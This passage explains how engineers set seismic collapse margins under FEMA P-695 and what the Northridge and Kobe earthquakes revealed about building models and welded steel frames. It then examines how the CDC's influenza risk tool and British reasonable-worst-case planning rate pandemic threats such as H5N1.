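The engineers then multiply this ratio by a factor that depends on the building and the local earthquake hazard. The factor corrects for the use of scaled-up records of ordinary earthquakes, which shake a damaged building harder than a rare, very strong earthquake would. Very strong shaking tends to be concentrated around certain rates of vibration. As a building is damaged, it sways more slowly and moves away from the rate at which the shaking is strongest. Scaled-up ordinary records lack this peak, so they keep shaking the damaged building too hard. If the factor is 1.25, the adjusted ratio in the example is 2.0.

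The adjusted ratio must reach a required value. If it falls short, the developers can tighten the design rules, limit where the system may be used, or lower the *R* factor, which makes the buildings stronger. They then repeat the analysis. Independent reviewers check the work. The council itself says the process leaves a lot of room for judgement and variation.

The method explicitly excludes very tall buildings, which respond differently and sway too slowly for the standard records to test properly. The limit is a natural period (the time a building takes to sway back and forth once) of 4.0 seconds, which corresponds to about 20 to 30 storeys for some frames and 30 to 40 for others. The first printing gave the limit as 0.4 seconds, which would have excluded most buildings of more than a few storeys. The Applied Technology Council's *Erratum* (2010) corrected it.

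### Weak evidence requires a larger margin

The required value depends on how good the evidence is. Assessors give a quality rating to each of three things: the design rules, the test data and the computer models. They consider how complete each one is and how much confidence it deserves. Each rating adds a certain amount of spread to the estimate of when a building would collapse:

| Quality rating | Spread |
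|---|---|
| Superior | 0.10 |
| Good | 0.20 |
| Fair | 0.35 |
| Poor | 0.50 |

Spread here means the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the collapse intensity. With a spread of 0.20, the true value could easily be about 20% higher or lower than the estimate. Earthquakes of the same overall strength also affect the same building differently, which normally adds a spread of 0.40 however good the evidence is.

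The assessors combine the four spreads by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. If all three ratings are "good", the total is:

√(0.40² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20²) = √0.28 ≈ 0.53

The method assumes that collapse intensities follow a lognormal curve, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, 10% of cases lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle. To keep the chance of collapse in the reference earthquake to 10%, the adjusted ratio must therefore be at least:

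exp(1.28 × total spread)

With three "good" ratings, the required ratio is about 1.97, so the hypothetical system with a ratio of 2.0 would just pass. If all three ratings were "fair", the system would fail, even with the same simulated strength.

| All three ratings | Total spread | Required ratio | Chance of collapse if the ratio is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 0.44 | 1.75 | 6% |
| Good | 0.53 | 1.97 | 10% |
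| Fair | 0.73 | 2.54 | 17% |
| Poor | 0.95 | 3.40 | 23% |

The 10% limit applies to the average ratio for each group of similar archetypes. Any single archetype may have up to a 20% chance of collapse, which lowers its required ratio to about 1.56 when all three ratings are "good". A system can therefore pass even if some of the buildings that use it have twice the 10% chance of collapse.

Developers can thus either make the building stronger or gather better evidence. Because the formula squares the spreads, the worst rating has the largest effect. A system with two "good" ratings and one "poor" one needs a ratio of 2.45. Raising both "good" ratings to "superior" would reduce this only to 2.32, but raising the "poor" rating to "good" would reduce it to 1.97. A developer with weak test data therefore gains little by refining the computer model.

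Even perfect evidence would not remove the margin, because earthquakes differ from one another. If the only spread were the 0.40 for those differences, the required ratio would still be 1.67.

### What the formula assumes

Combining the spreads this way is correct only if the errors are independent, and they may not be. The same team may write the design rules, choose the tests and build the models, and if it overlooks a type of failure, all three can be wrong in the same direction. In the extreme case, the three spreads of 0.20 would add up to 0.60. The total spread would then be 0.72 instead of 0.53, and a system that had barely passed would have a 17% chance of collapse instead of 10%.

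The formula also treats weak evidence as equally likely to be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A "poor" rating widens the range around the estimate but does not move its center. If models of a certain kind overstated the median collapse intensity by 30% on average, a system that barely passed with three "good" ratings would have about a 22% chance of collapse. A wider range protects somewhat against such a bias, but nobody can correct it fully without knowing that it exists.

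The four spreads are experts' estimates of how far wrong other experts might be, not figures derived from a large set of collapsed buildings. Nane and Cooke found that experts' ranges are usually too narrow, and if that is true here, the required margins are too small. The ratings are still a clear improvement on an unexplained *R* factor, because a critic can argue that the test data should be rated "fair" instead of "good" and calculate how much that would change the result.

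The 10% limit is also a judgement. The structural design software company ideCAD reproduces an explanation of the limits in ASCE 7-16, the 2016 edition of the US load standard. That explanation describes the collapse probabilities as "notional values" that express what the code committee intended and that nobody has validated by experience or in-depth analysis. The limit is 10% for ordinary buildings and 2.5% for the most essential ones, such as hospitals with emergency departments. With three "good" ratings, the 2.5% limit would replace 1.28 with 1.96 and raise the required ratio from 1.97 to about 2.8.

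### Applying the method to systems already approved

Engineers could at least check whether the new method agreed with the old judgements. In *Evaluation of the FEMA P-695 Methodology for Quantification of Building Seismic Performance*, Kircher, Deierlein and colleagues (2010) applied it to systems the codes already allowed and found that these generally provided the safety the codes intended, with certain exceptions.

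This result is only partly reassuring. The method was designed to give new systems roughly the level of safety that existing codes were meant to provide, so broad agreement with those codes was partly built in. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop this family of methods. The exceptions are more informative, because they show that the analysis could contradict the committees' earlier judgements. But all of the collapses were simulated, and only real earthquakes can show whether the computer models are right.

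FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High Seismic Regions* later found a more general problem. It examined typical designs for places with the most severe earthquake hazard, and the risk of collapse rose with the hazard in every model, whatever the building's height or material. Stronger shaking makes a building sway further, but the distance it can sway before collapsing doesn't increase to match, because designing for larger forces makes a building stronger without necessarily letting it bend further. A rule that gave adequate safety in most of the country could therefore give less safety where the shaking was worst.

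### Replacing one part with another

Many manufacturers want to replace only one part of an approved system, such as a wall panel or a brace. FEMA's *Quantification of Building Seismic Performance Factors* (2011), known as FEMA P-795, offers a simpler method than a full P-695 study for showing that the new part is equivalent to the one it replaces.

P-795 first determines which similarities matter. Courts have to argue about this, which makes legal analogies so difficult, but engineers can investigate it with simulations. P-795 changed one property of a part at a time in models of eight timber-framed buildings and six concrete ones, and observed how much each change affected collapse. It then classified the properties as highly important, moderately important or unimportant. The comparison concentrates on strength, stiffness and how far a part can deform before it fails.

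The manufacturer tests the new part and compares the results with tests of the approved one. The main requirement is that the new part can deform at least as far:

new part's typical limit ≥ approved part's typical limit × uncertainty penalty × strength penalty

The uncertainty penalty is larger when the test data or design rules for the new part are poor, so weak evidence again raises the requirement. The strength penalty applies if the new part is much weaker or much stronger than the old one. Extra strength in the wrong place can be dangerous because stronger panels used only in the upper storeys, for example, may concentrate more of the damage on the ground floor.

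The type of test matters too. FEMA shows that identical steel specimens can differ in apparent strength and in how far they deform, depending on the sequence of loads the laboratory applies. A manufacturer could make a part look better by choosing a gentler sequence, so the method restricts which sequences count. It also requires two kinds of test, one that pushes the part back and forth and one that pushes it steadily in one direction. Two parts can give the same results in the first test but differ in the second, and that difference may affect how easily a building collapses.

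Even an approved system must meet collapse criteria of its own before it can serve as a standard of comparison, because matching an unsafe part wouldn't make a new part safe. This requirement also reduces the danger that a long series of substitutions, each compared only with the last, will gradually shrink the margin.

The team tried the method on three products. One was a stapled timber wall, which they compared with the usual nailed wall. In laboratory tests of stapled walls, some staples pulled out, others sheared, and in some walls the timber split or an anchor rod failed. The team assessed the original design, then assessed it again with modifications.

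A second trial compared less similar components, buckling-restrained braces and ordinary steel braces. An ordinary brace buckles when an earthquake compresses it, which often decides how it performs. A buckling-restrained brace has a steel core inside a casing that prevents buckling. FEMA notes that the tests of ordinary braces did not cover the full range of designs, that some of the measured properties were approximate, and that comparing the braces alone might miss differences between the complete systems. For example, a brace can outperform the one it replaces in every laboratory test and still change how the rest of the building fails.

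## What did earthquakes show about the engineers' predictions?

The Northridge earthquake, which struck Los Angeles on January 17, 1994, tested both wooden houses and steel office buildings. Few of the newer wooden buildings collapsed, although later computer models predicted a high risk of collapse for many low-rise buildings. Engineers had trusted welded steel frames more than almost any other structural system, but about a hundred buildings with these frames cracked.

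### Low buildings that should have collapsed

FEMA P-695 simulations had supported many of the systems that codes already allowed, but most short-period buildings in the simulations exceeded the 10% limit on collapse risk. These buildings sway back and forth in less than about half a second, and in practice they are low buildings such as houses and shops. The calculated risk rose as the period got shorter. Low buildings of wood, reinforced masonry and braced steel make up more than 90% of U.S. buildings, so if the models were right, the code was failing for most of the buildings it covered.

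In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers had found in very simple models that yielding increases a structure's movement most when its period is short. But engineers who had inspected earthquake damage did not believe that low buildings collapsed as often as predicted. The Applied Technology Council's *Overview of FEMA P-2139* calls this gap the short-period building seismic performance paradox. FEMA began funding an investigation into it in 2013.

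### Red tags as a stand-in for collapse

The investigators first needed to know how often low buildings really collapse. In *Solutions to the Short-Period Building Performance Paradox*, Kircher, Filiatrault and colleagues (2020) used the safety inspections that followed the Northridge earthquake, in which inspectors put red tags on buildings they judged unsafe. The researchers took 186 census tracts, containing about 220,000 wooden buildings, where the average wooden building dated from 1960 or later. They plotted the share of these buildings with red tags against the strength of the shaking and fitted a curve. At 1.5 g, the reference shaking for areas of high earthquake hazard, the curve gives a red-tagged share of about 1%.

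Even in one of the hardest-hit tracts, inspectors red-tagged only 23 of about 900 newer wooden buildings, or 2.5%. One of the 23 was the Northridge Meadows apartment complex, whose collapse caused 16 of the earthquake's 26 building-related deaths.

Modern low buildings collapse too rarely to fit a curve to the collapses, but inspectors issued red tags across the whole region. They also tagged badly damaged buildings that were still standing, so the tags probably overstate the collapse rate. This error strengthens the case against the old models, because if the true rate at 1.5 g was below 1%, a prediction above 10% was even further off.

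Kircher and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the data and set a benchmark of no more than 2% for one-storey wooden buildings. Taller wooden buildings had received red tags about 2.5 times as often, so the benchmark for them was 5%.

The benchmarks come from one earthquake in one region. A year after Northridge, an earthquake in Kobe, Japan, destroyed or severely damaged about 150,000 of the area's estimated 800,000 buildings. Japanese construction is too different for a direct comparison, but about 90% of those damaged buildings stood within five kilometres of the fault rupture, where the shaking was much stronger than at Northridge. Modern wooden buildings may also withstand up to 50% less shaking in subduction earthquakes, which occur where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, than in earthquakes like Northridge, according to simulations in *Hazard-consistent seismic losses and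 collapse capacities for light-frame wood buildings*.

### What the models had left out

The older models omitted much of what holds up a wooden building in an earthquake. Designers count only the structural walls, which have wood panels fixed to the frame, but exterior stucco and interior plasterboard also add a great deal of strength, even though nobody designs them to resist earthquakes. When Kircher and colleagues removed these finishes from their improved models, the calculated collapse rates generally rose above the benchmarks.

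Some older models also predicted collapse too early. They assumed that a building would collapse once it moved a certain multiple of the distance at which it first yields. A stiff, low building yields after moving very little, so the models allowed it very little movement before collapse. In real earthquakes and full-scale tests on shaking platforms, the ground floor could lean by 10% of its height or more before the building fell. According to the Applied Technology Council's *Report Highlights*, the old limits were flawed and the improved models solve the paradox.

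The results for wooden buildings show how far that is true:

| Type of wooden building | Storeys | Benchmark | Calculated chance of collapse at 1.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1 | 2% | 1.6–1.8% |
| House | 2 | 5% | 2.6–3.0% |
| Apartments | 1 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Apartments | 2 | 5% | 3.3% |
| Apartments | 4 | 5% | 17.2% |
| Commercial | 1 | 2% | 7.3% |
| Commercial | 2 | 5% | 13.4% |
| Commercial | 4 | 5% | 19.0% |

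The paradox no longer appears for houses and small apartment buildings. But the models still put every commercial building above its benchmark, and the larger ones and the four-storey apartments above the code's 10% limit. These buildings may really be more dangerous, since their models had less spare strength, or the models may still be missing something. The red tags can't show which is true because most of the data come from one-storey buildings.

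The good match for houses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team set out to build models that would agree with what inspectors had seen, so Northridge could not independently test them. Still, laboratory tests supported the changes, and another method had erred in the same direction. *Benchmarking FEMA P-58 repair costs and unsafe placards for the Northridge Earthquake* (Cook, Liel and colleagues, 2021) simulated the earthquake's effects on about 2.6 million buildings. Its method predicted higher repair costs and more unsafe buildings than the records showed, especially for wooden buildings in weak or moderate shaking.

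The project's models of low steel-braced buildings mostly met the same benchmarks, although there were too few real collapses to set separate benchmarks for steel. Small design changes could substantially change the chance of collapse. A four-storey model had a 6% chance of collapse with one arrangement of braces and 21% with another. In a two-storey model, the engineers used fewer braces and, as a rule required, compensated by designing for 30% more force. The building was still weaker, and its chance of collapse rose from 3.4% to 11.1%.

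### The reputation of welded steel frames

A moment frame is a building frame whose beams and columns meet at rigid joints. It resists sideways forces by bending, without diagonal braces or solid walls to stiffen it. Engineers valued welded steel moment frames because they expected the frames to be ductile, meaning able to bend permanently without losing strength. Many thought an earthquake could not make one collapse.

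Hamburger and Malley (2019), in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, trace this confidence to the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which the city's steel-framed high-rises survived remarkably well. Masonry walls had provided most of those buildings' resistance to sideways forces, but engineers considered the walls architectural and left them out of their calculations, much as they later did with plasterboard. After the Second World War, architects replaced the masonry with glass, so the steel joints had to resist those forces alone.

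Later earthquakes barely tested the reputation, though they seemed to confirm it. According to Reis and Bonowitz's *Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings in Earthquakes*, major earthquakes had shaken only a handful of modern welded frames before 1989. Engineers closely inspected fewer than a dozen after the Alaska earthquake of 1964, the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 and the Mexico City earthquake of 1985 combined. In 1976, when Guatemala City's steel high-rise came through an earthquake unharmed, one engineer pointed out that this was hardly a test of steel, since the 21-storey concrete building next door had survived too.

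The record was also clean partly because engineers had not looked for damage. They eventually inspected about 30 welded frames shaken by the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and found damaged joints in five. Nearly all of these inspections came after the 1994 Northridge earthquake had shown what to look for. A sixteen-storey Los Angeles building that engineers had judged undamaged in 1971 suffered significant damage in 1994.

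### What the laboratory tests had shown

Laboratory tests had given plenty of warning. Over thirty years, researchers tested more than a hundred joints between beams and columns, and some fractured suddenly in nearly every test programme. The researchers usually blamed poor workmanship and drew encouraging conclusions.

In 1985, a team tested eight half-size joints for a 47-storey building in San Francisco. They wanted each joint to rotate permanently by at least 2% (0.02 radians), plus a safety factor, before it failed. One joint had an obvious defect. Of the other seven, three exceeded 5%, but four failed at an average of 1.7%. The team concluded that the tests had verified the design.

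Three years later, researchers compared the rotation of 18 joints with the 1.5% they expected a strong earthquake to demand. Only seven exceeded it by a tenth or more. The researchers blamed six of the other eleven results on welders who did not know the process, and concluded that "well fabricated connections are adequate". That may have been true, but a building's safety depends on how well its joints were actually welded.

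Michael Engelhardt and A. S. Husain took the failures more seriously. A month before the earthquake, they reported in an article that only one of their eight joints had reached 1.5% and that all eight had fractured at or near a weld. A welding expert had already complained that their workmanship should not be treated as typical of the industry. After the earthquake, inspectors found similar faults in many buildings. Egor Popov, who had led much of the earlier research, later regretted that he "wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were".

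The tests had also used small beams. Before Northridge, nobody had tested one deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot, but many of the joints that broke held beams 30 or 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot. Beams had become larger during the 1980s because a few heavy frames cost less than many light ones. A later analysis of 91 tests found that the deeper the beam, the less a joint could bend before it failed. Beam size was what lawyers would call a relevant difference between the tested joints and the ones in real buildings.

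Building codes nevertheless favoured the familiar joint. From 1988 the Uniform Building Code, which California used, accepted it without further proof. Engineers who wanted to use another kind had to show that it was adequate and design it for 125% of the beam's strength. Yet the code made no allowance for the familiar joint's erratic performance in tests.

### Cracks behind the ceilings

Workers found some of the first cracks at the Getty museum, where the steel was still exposed because the building was unfinished. At Santa Clarita City Hall, an engineer opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head. Many damaged buildings looked normal from the outside, so inspectors had to strip away finishes and fireproofing to reach the joints. Red tags worked well enough for wooden buildings because collapse is easy to see, but they would have missed much of this damage.

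But estimates of the damage were soon too high. The *Project Description* of the SAC Joint Venture, the partnership that FEMA funded to study the problem, reports fractures in more than 200 buildings. Reis and Bonowitz, who worked for the same partnership, call that figure unsupported and think the number is probably about 100. Early inspectors had counted small welding flaws that predated the earthquake, and these made up about two thirds of the reported damage.

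Reis and Bonowitz identified 155 buildings with enough inspected joints to give a useful result:

| Share of inspected joints with damage | Buildings |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| Up to 5% | 18 |
| 5–10% | 19 |
| 10–20% | 29 |
| 20–50% | 21 |
| More than 50% | 3 |

No welded steel frame collapsed, so the buildings met the code's basic aim. But the frames were much less ductile than the engineers had claimed. Many joints broke after bending very little, and some broke before the frame had yielded at all.

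The absence of collapses is also limited evidence. Relatively few welded frames stood where the shaking was strongest. Even if the 155 buildings had been independent trials at the reference shaking, the rule of three would only put the chance of collapse below about 2%. The SAC Joint Venture reported that 10% of steel buildings designed to the Japanese standards of the time collapsed in Kobe, although Japanese engineers generally used different joints.

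The authorities acted quickly. In August 1994 the city of Los Angeles suspended the rule that accepted the standard joint. In September the publishers of the Uniform Building Code removed the rule nationally and required engineers to support their designs with tests that bend a joint back and forth. A $12 million research programme then found many causes of the failures, including the shape of the joint, poor welding and inspection, and poorly controlled steel and weld metal. The programme led to new design guidelines in 2000 and later new standards for steel and welding. Hamburger and Malley say that code writers became much more cautious about introducing new systems.

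Under the new test requirement, engineers eventually had to provide only two or three matching tests, which Reis and Bonowitz think repeated the old neglect of reliability. A joint that fails one time in five has about an even chance of passing three independent tests.

Los Angeles also ordered owners to inspect commercial steel-framed buildings, but only in areas where engineers had already found serious damage to buildings of any kind. The order exempted downtown, where the shaking had been lighter. Few people had looked for damage there, so the records contain little evidence about the tallest towers.

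### Do quality ratings follow the evidence?

FEMA P-695 now requires engineers to rate the quality of their evidence, which should discourage them from relying too heavily on a few favourable tests. But in 33 studies that assigned these ratings, most clustered at "good" and did not track the number of tests. One system was rated "superior" with 9 tests, while another was rated "fair" with 44. If the rating for test data drops from "superior" to "fair" while the other two ratings stay at "good", the required collapse margin rises from about 1.90 to 2.16, so the rating can determine whether a system passes.

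There can be good reasons for such differences. Nine tests that push full-size parts until they fail may be more useful than 44 that stop early, and the Applied Technology Council says much of the existing test data stops short of the movement at which buildings collapse. Similarly, more tests of small welded joints would not have shown how 36-inch beams behave. But assessors may instead choose "good" when they aren't sure, in which case the rating carries little information.

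Thirty-three studies are too few to show which explanation is right. In a sample that size, a correlation between ratings and test numbers must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A modest correlation could easily go undetected, especially when most of the ratings are the same.

### A prediction that still lacks a test

FEMA's finding that the risk of collapse rises with the earthquake hazard also comes from simulations. The study, published in 2024, covered about 800 model buildings of wood, steel and concrete, in shaking up to twice the 1.5 g used in the earlier work. Where the hazard was greatest, the chance of collapse could exceed the 10% limit. The regions with shaking above 1.5 g contain about 43 million people and 11% of the country's buildings.

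All the models with buckling-restrained braces, whatever their strength, reached the point of collapse when one storey leaned by roughly 9.5% to 10% of its height. This was evidence against the team's first explanation, which blamed a lack of spare strength rather than the limit on how far a building can sway.

When Kircher and colleagues wrote in 2020, engineers had essentially no experience of how modern low buildings behave in shaking much stronger than 1.5 g. In 2024, FEMA still qualified its warning with "if these analytical predictions are valid".

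The earlier false alarm about low buildings is a reason for doubt. Most of the 800 models were also simplified and represented typical designs rather than buildings designed in detail. But this time the team included partitions and other parts that designers normally ignore. The improved wooden models, which had matched the Northridge data for houses, also show the trend. When the researchers designed a two-storey apartment building for shaking 50% stronger and then simulated that shaking, its chance of collapse rose from 3.3% to 15.7%. The structural walls were 50% stronger, but the plasterboard and stucco were not, so the building as a whole gained less strength than it needed.

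This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because Charles Kircher was technical director of both projects. The general trend still seems credible because it appears in every system the researchers modelled and has a plausible physical cause, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy.

FEMA suggests that code committees consider requiring stronger buildings in these regions, because designing buildings that can lean further would take extensive research and perhaps major changes in engineering practice. It warns that if the committees do nothing, they will in effect have accepted a higher chance of collapse there.

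## How do pandemic planners rate a threat that has not happened?

Engineers who assess a new structural system require a larger safety margin when their evidence is weak. Pandemic planners usually rate the evidence separately, without adjusting their estimate of the risk. They also have to choose which threats to prioritize, because many influenza viruses infect animals without spreading among people, and no government can prepare equally for all of them.

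In October 2022, H5N1 bird flu broke out on a mink farm in Spain. Mink are mammals, and the virus may have passed between them. The following April, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked experts to rate a virus from the farm. The CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Virus Report* (2023) gives it two scores, 5.13 and 6.24 on a scale from 1 to 10, and classes both as moderate risk.

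### Ten scores and two questions

The first score is for emergence, the risk that the virus will gain the ability to spread easily from person to person. The second is for impact, the harm it could do if that happened. The CDC calls scores below 4.0 low, scores from 4.0 to 7.9 moderate, and scores of 8.0 or more high.

Both ratings come from the same ten elements, which experts score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 using written definitions. *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) gives the definition for antiviral drugs as an example. A virus scores 1 to 3 if it has no important resistance to approved drugs, 4 to 7 if it resists only an older class, and 8 to 10 if it resists any drug in the main class.

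Experts score only the elements they know about. The CDC averages the scores for each element, multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results. For the mink virus, four elements made up about two thirds of the emergence score:

| Element | Average score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 4.60 | 0.2929 | 1.347 |
| Spread between laboratory animals | 3.67 | 0.1929 | 0.708 |
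| Binding to human receptors | 3.00 | 0.1429 | 0.429 |
| Lack of immunity in the population | 9.20 | 0.1096 | 1.008 |
| Six other elements | 3.25 to 8.17 | 0.2618 | 1.640 |
| **Emergence score** | | | **5.132** |

The virus scored as low risk on receptors because it still attached mainly to the kind found in birds, but as high risk on immunity because hardly anyone was immune to it.

The CDC rates impact with the same ten scores but weights them differently. Disease severity has the ninth-largest weight for emergence and the largest for impact, so the mink virus's severity score of 7.50 added only 0.16 to its emergence score but 2.20 to its impact score.

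Neither total is a probability. A score of 5.13 doesn't mean a 51% chance of a pandemic, and the CDC doesn't specify a period in which the virus might emerge.

### Weights from a ranking

The weights look like measurements, but they come from a ranking. The CDC asked 29 experts how important each element was to each question. For emergence, 27 of them called human infections "most important", and 24 called antiviral drugs and disease severity "not relevant". The CDC then turned the agreed order into weights. The weight for the element in position *k* is:

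w_k = (1/10) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/10)

For the top element, the terms in brackets run from 1 to 1/10 and add up to 2.929, so the weight is 0.2929. The sum for the second element leaves out the first term, which gives a weight of 0.1929. The sum for the last element includes only 1/10, which gives a weight of 0.01.

The formula makes sense for someone who knows only the order of importance. With two elements, the more important one must have a weight between 0.5 and 1, so the formula gives it the midpoint, 0.75, and gives the other 0.25. With ten elements, it also averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. But the weights would be the same whether the experts thought the top element was slightly more important than the second or ten times as important.

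The weights also depend on how many elements are on the list. *Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses* (Yamaji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool from the World Health Organization (WHO), which uses seven elements to rate the likelihood of human-to-human spread. Human infections again rank first, but with a weight of 0.370 instead of the CDC's 0.293. The weight is higher because the list is shorter, not because anyone found that human infections were more informative than the CDC thought.

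Close calls in the ranking also affect the score. Trock and colleagues describe receptor binding and population immunity together as third in importance, but the formula requires one to rank above the other, and receptor binding was ranked higher. Swapping them would raise the mink virus's emergence score from 5.13 to 5.34.

A more serious problem is that adding the scores lets a high score on one element offset a low score on another. Suppose a virus scored 1 for receptor binding and 10 for everything else. Its emergence score would be about 8.7, well inside the high band, even though a virus that barely binds to human receptors may be unable to spread among people. The total can also count the same advantage several times, although the tool's designers wanted the ten elements to be independent. For example, a virus that binds well to human receptors will probably infect more people and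 spread more easily between ferrets.

### How good is the evidence?

The experts also rate their confidence in the data, which is different from the probability that a claim is true. Two people can give the same probability based on very different evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads will give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and someone who knows nothing about a possibly biased coin may also say 50%. After three heads in a row, the first person will still say about 50%, but the second might reasonably say 80%.

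For the mink virus, the average confidence rating was 2.32, and individual ratings ranged from 1.0 to 4.0. The CDC's report doesn't define either end of the scale, so readers can compare the average with those in other CDC reports but can't tell how much confidence 2.32 represents. The scale can't be quite the same as the one in the WHO's tool, which grew out of the CDC's. The WHO's scale starts at 1, while ratings in the CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Virus Report* (2024), on an H5N1 virus from Texas, went down to 0. On the WHO's scale, 1 means expert judgement alone and 5 means high confidence based on reliable datasets, so 2.32 would be closer to judgement than to data.

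Confidence doesn't affect the risk score. This is reasonable in a ranking, because if weak evidence raised the score, the least studied viruses would rank highest whether or not they were dangerous. But someone who sees only the score can't tell when the evidence is weak.

Missing evidence can make a virus look safer. In April 2013 the CDC assessed H7N9, a bird flu virus that had just begun to infect people in China. Nobody had yet tested how it spread between laboratory animals, and the scoring table lists 1, the lowest possible score, for that element. The total emergence score was 5.2. A month later, preliminary results raised the element to 7 and the total to 6.2. The CDC had recognized the problem in April and had also calculated the total with 7 and 10 in place of the 1, which gave 6.4 and 7.0. The range from 5.2 to 7.0 summarized what the CDC knew much better than any single score.

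Trock and colleagues warn that the scores may create "a sense of precision that is unfounded". The experts therefore also give the lowest and highest scores they would accept from a colleague. These ranges differ from the ones Nane and Cooke tested, which were supposed to contain a known true value. No later discovery can show that the "true" score for receptor binding was 4, so nobody can check whether the experts' ranges are too narrow.

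### A check that could not fail

The experts disagreed most about the mink virus's genes and its spread between animals. The CDC recalculated the totals using the lowest and highest scores that anyone had given for these two elements, and the virus stayed in the moderate category.

Disagreement about those two elements could not have changed the virus's moderate rating. The emergence score would have been 4.3 if every expert had scored both elements 1, and 6.6 if every expert had scored both 10. Both scores are moderate, and the impact score would have moved even less. The moderate band is almost four points wide, so a virus near the middle will stay in it through most changes to one or two elements. It would have been more useful to check how far the virus could move in the ranking.

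### Ranking without predicting

Planners mostly need the ranking, because they use it to decide which viruses to study and which vaccines to develop. Compared with the 23 other viruses the CDC had scored, the mink virus ranked eleventh for emergence and seventh for impact. On the report's chart, a pig virus from China scored highest for emergence and a later H7N9 virus scored highest for impact, both with 7.5. A duck virus the CDC uses as an example of low risk scored 2.3 for emergence and 2.4 for impact.

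A ranking means only that the people who made it think one virus deserves more attention than another. Even that comparison is rough when different panels score the viruses. Experts from two agencies scored the mink virus, and some could score all ten elements. A year later, the CDC had experts from six agencies score the Texas virus and limited each expert to five elements.

The CDC describes its method as "an evaluative tool, not a predictive tool", so no single pandemic could prove the scores wrong. If a virus near the bottom of the list caused the next one, the CDC could truthfully reply that it had made no prediction. People could eventually check whether the viruses that began spreading among humans had usually ranked high, but pandemics are too rare for that check to help anyone now.

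### H5N1 since 2024

H5N1 reached American dairy cows in 2024. The Texas virus, which came from an infected farm worker, had an emergence score of 5.79, 0.66 higher than the mink virus's. Nearly all of the increase (0.64) came from one element of the score, spread between laboratory animals. The Texas virus had spread through the air between ferrets in four of six cases, which earlier related viruses had not clearly done.

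The CDC scored two more H5N1 viruses in March 2025. A California virus of the type found in dairy cows received 5.59 for emergence and 5.91 for impact. A Washington State virus of a type common in wild birds received 5.21 and 6.00. By then the list had grown to 27 viruses, and the Chinese pig virus was still at the top, according to the blog post *CDC Adds 2 New H5N1 Viruses to Their IRAT List* (2025) on Avian Flu Diary.

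In the CDC's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (2025), the experts rated viruses and not the government, so their scores can't "validate the proactive, coordinated U.S. government response", as the agency says they do.

A few infections can change these ratings greatly. In June 2021 the WHO's experts gave viruses of this H5 family only 2.75 for disease severity, because none of the seven people known to have caught them had symptoms. By April 2023, five of nine more recent patients had been severely ill, and the CDC's experts gave the mink virus 7.50. Most of the 70 Americans later infected, from 2024 to early 2025, had mild illness.

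The CDC rates the present danger to the public separately from the danger a virus may pose if it changes. *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025), dated February 28, rated the risk to the general population as low, because the likelihood of infection was very low and the impact would be moderate. For people in contact with infected animals, the risk was moderate to high. H5N1 could therefore be a "low" risk to the public and a "moderate" pandemic risk without contradiction.

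The CDC had "moderate confidence" in this assessment because some places tested animals much more than others, and nobody knew how many wild birds carried the virus or how often they infected people. The term describes the evidence, but a hurried reader could easily think it means that the risk is moderate or that the assessment has about a 50% chance of being right. PAHO's *Public health risk assessment* (2024), from the WHO's regional office for the Americas, is even easier to misread because it uses "Moderate" for both the risk and the confidence in the information.

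The CDC also listed what would change its assessment, including spread between people outside a household, sustained spread in pigs, and more cases with no link to animals. This list is the most useful part of the document for anyone who later wants to hold the CDC to its assessment. Some items are vague, such as "large or sudden increases" in cases, which has no number for what counts as large.

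Similar words also mean different things to different organisations. In May 2026, the UN's food and health agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health rated the risk of infection for people who work with animals "low to moderate" (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026). The year before, the CDC had said "moderate to high", but its rating covered only the United States and included the impact of an infection as well as its likelihood. *Trait-based ViTAP assessment of pandemic potential for US avian influenza A (H5N1)* (Jones and Beitelshees, 2026) used another scoring system and gave the American viruses 3.28 out of 5, or "moderate-high" risk. Without the definitions, readers can't tell whether these assessors disagree.

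Five more Americans caught H5N1 in October and November 2026, three in Washington State and two in Oregon, according to a European assessment quoted in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). One of them, who had other health conditions, died on November 1. The WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) calls this the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. Investigators found no spread between people, and the WHO kept its rating of the risk to the public at low. The CDC did the same, according to Xinhua's *世卫：美国报告3例感染禽流感病例 1人死亡* (2026).

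The death is consistent with the rating, because a virus can kill a farm worker without threatening the wider public. But two years without a pandemic don't confirm the rating, because even if the yearly risk were 10%, two years would usually pass without one.

### Planning for a reasonable worst case

British planners also ask how bad a pandemic could plausibly be. Their "reasonable worst case" is a severe scenario that excludes the most unlikely versions. In the pandemic scenario of the 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, which is roughly 840,000 deaths in a country of about 67 million. The government put the chance of such a scenario at 5% to 25% over five years.

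Planners who adopt a reasonable worst case claim that the scenario is plausible enough to prepare for and that anything much worse is too unlikely to plan around. They don't claim that it will happen or that it is the most likely kind of pandemic, so a mild pandemic doesn't prove them wrong. But if they drew up worst cases for many different threats and events often turned out worse, the worst cases would clearly be too low. How often events can exceed them before that is true depends on what "reasonable" means, and planners seldom define it as a percentage.

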